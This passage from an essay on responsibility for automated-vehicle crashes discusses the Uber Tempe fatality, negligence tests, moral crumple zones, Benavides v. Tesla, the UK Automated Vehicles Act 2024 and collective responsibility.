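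Researchers can repair the formula by dividing the difference in value by a fixed amount in the same units, such as the size of mistake careful operators often make. They would have to estimate that amount from how such operators behave. Until they do, the score reliably shows which action was best but not how bad the others were.

### The negligence test

American courts have an older test that does not depend on units. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

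B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. In the example, the precaution is stopping. Its burden is at most 1 and the expected harm is 2, so going ahead is negligent. Multiplying all the costs by ten changes both sides equally and leaves the verdict alone.

The test gives a yes or no, so it cannot rank two negligent people. It also weighs one party's expense against another's loss, since the company pays for the precaution and the cyclist suffers the injury. Many people think a company may not endanger someone just because protecting them would cost slightly more than their injuries are worth. The test is most convincing when a precaution is cheap, because then it hardly matters how one values an injury.

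This makes it useful for judging organisations. If a rear sensor costs £1,500 and lasts five years, fitting the delivery company's 200 vehicles costs £60,000 a year. If the sensors prevent six of the seven cycle-lane injuries each year, that is £10,000 per injury prevented, and few people would defend a company that refused to pay it.

The Tempe operator should have left her phone alone, which would have been almost no burden. Investigators have to apply either test to her choice to look at the phone, not to the last few seconds. Someone looking at a phone has seen nothing alarming, so carrying on in those seconds would count as perfectly reasonable. Looking away was an earlier fault, and it explains why she knew so little by then.

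### Who created the conditions

Uber had removed several protections before that evening. The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car's original system would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research body, got similar results on a test track.

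About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, noting anything unusual. A simpler tablet let one person do both jobs, so the company could run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the change left no second person to keep watch or remind the driver of her duties, and gave her a reason to look away from the road.

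Uber did not make up for the loss by checking on its operators. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The company therefore knew that operators broke its rule against using phones, and it could have used the recordings to find out how often.

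These decisions were worse together than separately. An engineer who delays emergency braking while two people watch the road is relying on a reasonable backup. When a manager then removes one of them, the backup is weaker, and someone should reconsider the delay. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no background in safety management, so it is unclear who would have noticed the combination.

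Uber could also foresee the particular danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for jaywalkers while running software that did not account for them. After the crash it changed the radar frequency so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, ended the one-second delay and put the second operator back, all of which it could have done before. It resumed testing nine months later.

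The NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside Uber: Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Her decision does little to excuse the other contributors, because people often cross roads in the wrong place and both the car and its operator were supposed to cope with it.

Decisions made in advance also deserve stricter judgment because the people who made them had time to think. The UK Supreme Court took this view in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), a case brought by soldiers and their families over deaths and injuries in Iraq. In a passage that Devitt quotes, the court held that decisions about training or equipment made before deployment are easier to fault than those made in contact with the enemy. It is harder to find a person on the spot at fault when earlier decisions left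 them fewer choices.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and their media coverage. One was the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the coverage focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

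Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's behaviour despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest operator. An operator can end up in this role by accident or by design.

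The legal aftermath in Tempe looks like an example. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, avoiding a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone (Fortune, 2018). In March 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and that police should investigate the operator further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors then charged the operator with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement (Newsday, 2023). The sentence was three years of supervised probation.

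When Judge Garbarino accepted the plea, he decided only that the operator was guilty of one offence. He did not decide whether Uber was also at fault, so Devitt is wrong to write that the judge found the operator "solely liable" and entirely blameworthy. The only source Devitt cites for this claim is a news article from March 2019, more than four years before the plea, and the decision announced that month came from a prosecutor, not a judge. A decision not to prosecute Uber does not clear it of moral fault either, because a moral judgment does not require the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal case needs.

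The offence is also narrower than liability for the death. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, whether or not any harm follows. She was therefore convicted for the risk she took, as philosophers who doubt that bad luck makes people more blameworthy would recommend.

### The case for still blaming this operator

Devitt argues that the operator was in an impossible position, because decades of research show that people cannot keep watching a machine that almost never fails. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Her lawyer told the court that with a single employee in the car, a crash was a matter of "not … if but when".

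This argument would excuse an operator who was trying to watch the road and whose attention drifted. It is a much weaker excuse for one who repeatedly looked at a phone. Although vigilance fades involuntarily, she chose to look at something else, and could have chosen otherwise at any of the 23 glances. The NTSB itself calls an earlier glance of 26.5 seconds "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". If she found the job too dull to do safely, she could have stopped the car and said so.

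Her conduct also made a difference to the outcome, because a careful replacement in the same seat would probably have seen Herzberg in time. By contrast, a replacement for the delivery operator would have had the same image, which did not show the cyclist.

Uber was also at fault, because it could predict that some operators would look at their phones. This does not excuse the operator. A shop can predict that some customers will steal, and should lock up its jewellery, but the thief is still to blame. The operator was partly a moral crumple zone because, besides the blame she deserved for her own recklessness, she absorbed blame that belonged to people who had removed the protections against such recklessness.

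### Comparative fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In civil cases that use comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, which determines how much that party pays. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided fault between a distracted driver and Tesla.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

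On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the result may still change.

The verdict shows that a court can hold a driver mainly at fault without clearing the manufacturer. The percentages are rough, since no formula produced the 33% and another jury might have chosen 20% or 50%. They also do not measure how badly each party behaved. The manufacturer has to pay most of the money despite its smaller share of fault, because the award includes punitive damages, which punish conduct that jurors find especially wrong.

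The percentages of fault would have mattered less in the Tempe case. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so Uber would probably have owed Herzberg's family the operator's share as well as its own. A jury that divided the fault would still have put on record that both Uber and the operator were at fault, but the settlement prevented that.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

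Britain's Automated Vehicles Act settles more of the question of responsibility before any harm occurs. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

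While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The immunity ends if the vehicle asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user also remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed company must detect and respond to problems. Under an earlier law, an injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer without first proving who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

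The Tempe operator would have had no immunity under this Act. Her job was to watch the road and intervene immediately, so the car was not self-driving in the Act's sense. The delivery company's vehicles might qualify as self-driving if they wait safely until someone answers an alert, and the company would then carry the main responsibility. They should not qualify if they depend on a person at a desk to stop them within four seconds.

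Deciding in advance lets operators know what they can be held responsible for and makes it harder to shift the blame to them afterwards. But general rules fit some cases badly. A user-in-charge who sees a child in the road and does nothing would apparently keep the immunity, although most people would blame her. The government aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet shown how it works.

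### Command responsibility

Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his or her effective control. This applies if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished.

The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot have criminal intent. The legal scholar M. T. Miller, whose 2020 article Devitt discusses, instead uses it to define how much control a commander must keep. Commanders have a duty to prevent violations of the laws of war, so meaningful human control is whatever control they need to fulfil that duty. They must understand what the weapon is for and what it can and cannot do, and limit where and for how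 long it operates. They may also need to supervise it more closely when many civilians are nearby.

Outside war, the same idea works as a moral test for managers. Uber's managers knew of 18 cases of phone use and should have known there were probably more. Watching a sample of recordings every week would have been a reasonable measure, but they did not do it. The statute is more lenient with civilian superiors, who are responsible only if they knew of their subordinates' crimes or "consciously disregarded" clear information about them. The managers might escape blame under that standard, since they did punish the operators they caught. Their fault seems closer to negligence than to recklessness.

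### Miller's account of collective responsibility

Applying command responsibility still requires identifying one superior. Seumas Miller, who argued in 2025 that autonomous weapons do not create a gap in moral responsibility, starts from the fact that people do most things together. On his account, each member of a group is individually responsible for their own contribution, and all members are jointly responsible for what they bring about, or fail to prevent, together. The group is not an extra agent that takes the blame in their place. Some members may bear more responsibility because they knew more or had more power.

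In the Tempe case, the engineers who did not account for jaywalkers, the managers who removed the second operator, the supervisors who did not watch the recordings, and the operator were jointly running tests on a public road. None of them intended Herzberg's death, but they shared a duty to run the tests safely.

The account of joint responsibility is weaker when members did not know what the others were doing. An engineer who believed that every car still had two operators did not knowingly take part in running tests with one. Blaming that engineer requires showing that he should have asked, or that somebody should have told him. Joint responsibility therefore depends on the same questions about foresight as individual responsibility, and also on who was supposed to share information.

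### Does shared blame become nobody's blame?

A common objection to sharing responsibility among dozens of people is that each can blame the others, and no one feels obliged to change anything. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" and described it as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were blaming the computer, accepting bugs as inevitable, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. A prosecutor or an angry family may reasonably prefer to hold one clearly guilty person responsible.

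Part of the objection confuses blame with money. Damages are a fixed sum, so if one party pays more, another can pay less, but blame is not divided this way. If two lifeguards both leave a pool for lunch and a child drowns, neither one's blame is halved because the other left too. Likewise, the Tempe operator is no less at fault for looking at her phone because investigators found that supervisors ignored the recordings, and her lapse does not reduce the supervisors' fault. Even with damages, some courts can order any one of several wrongdoers to pay the whole sum and let them settle the shares among themselves, though Florida has largely abandoned that rule.

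The objection holds when responsibility is shared vaguely, so an inquiry should tie each share to a person and a decision. In the delivery case, the engineer who allowed cycle lanes, the buyer who chose the vehicles and the manager who set the operator's workload can each explain their choice and correct it. The operator may have nothing to apologise for. An inquiry can assign responsibility this way only if the company recorded who decided what, and a company that expects blame has a motive not to. Regulators should therefore require such records and treat missing ones as evidence against the company.

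There will still be accidents in which many people each made a small, understandable mistake and none deserves much blame. Singling out one person to blame would be unfair, and that person would probably be the operator again.
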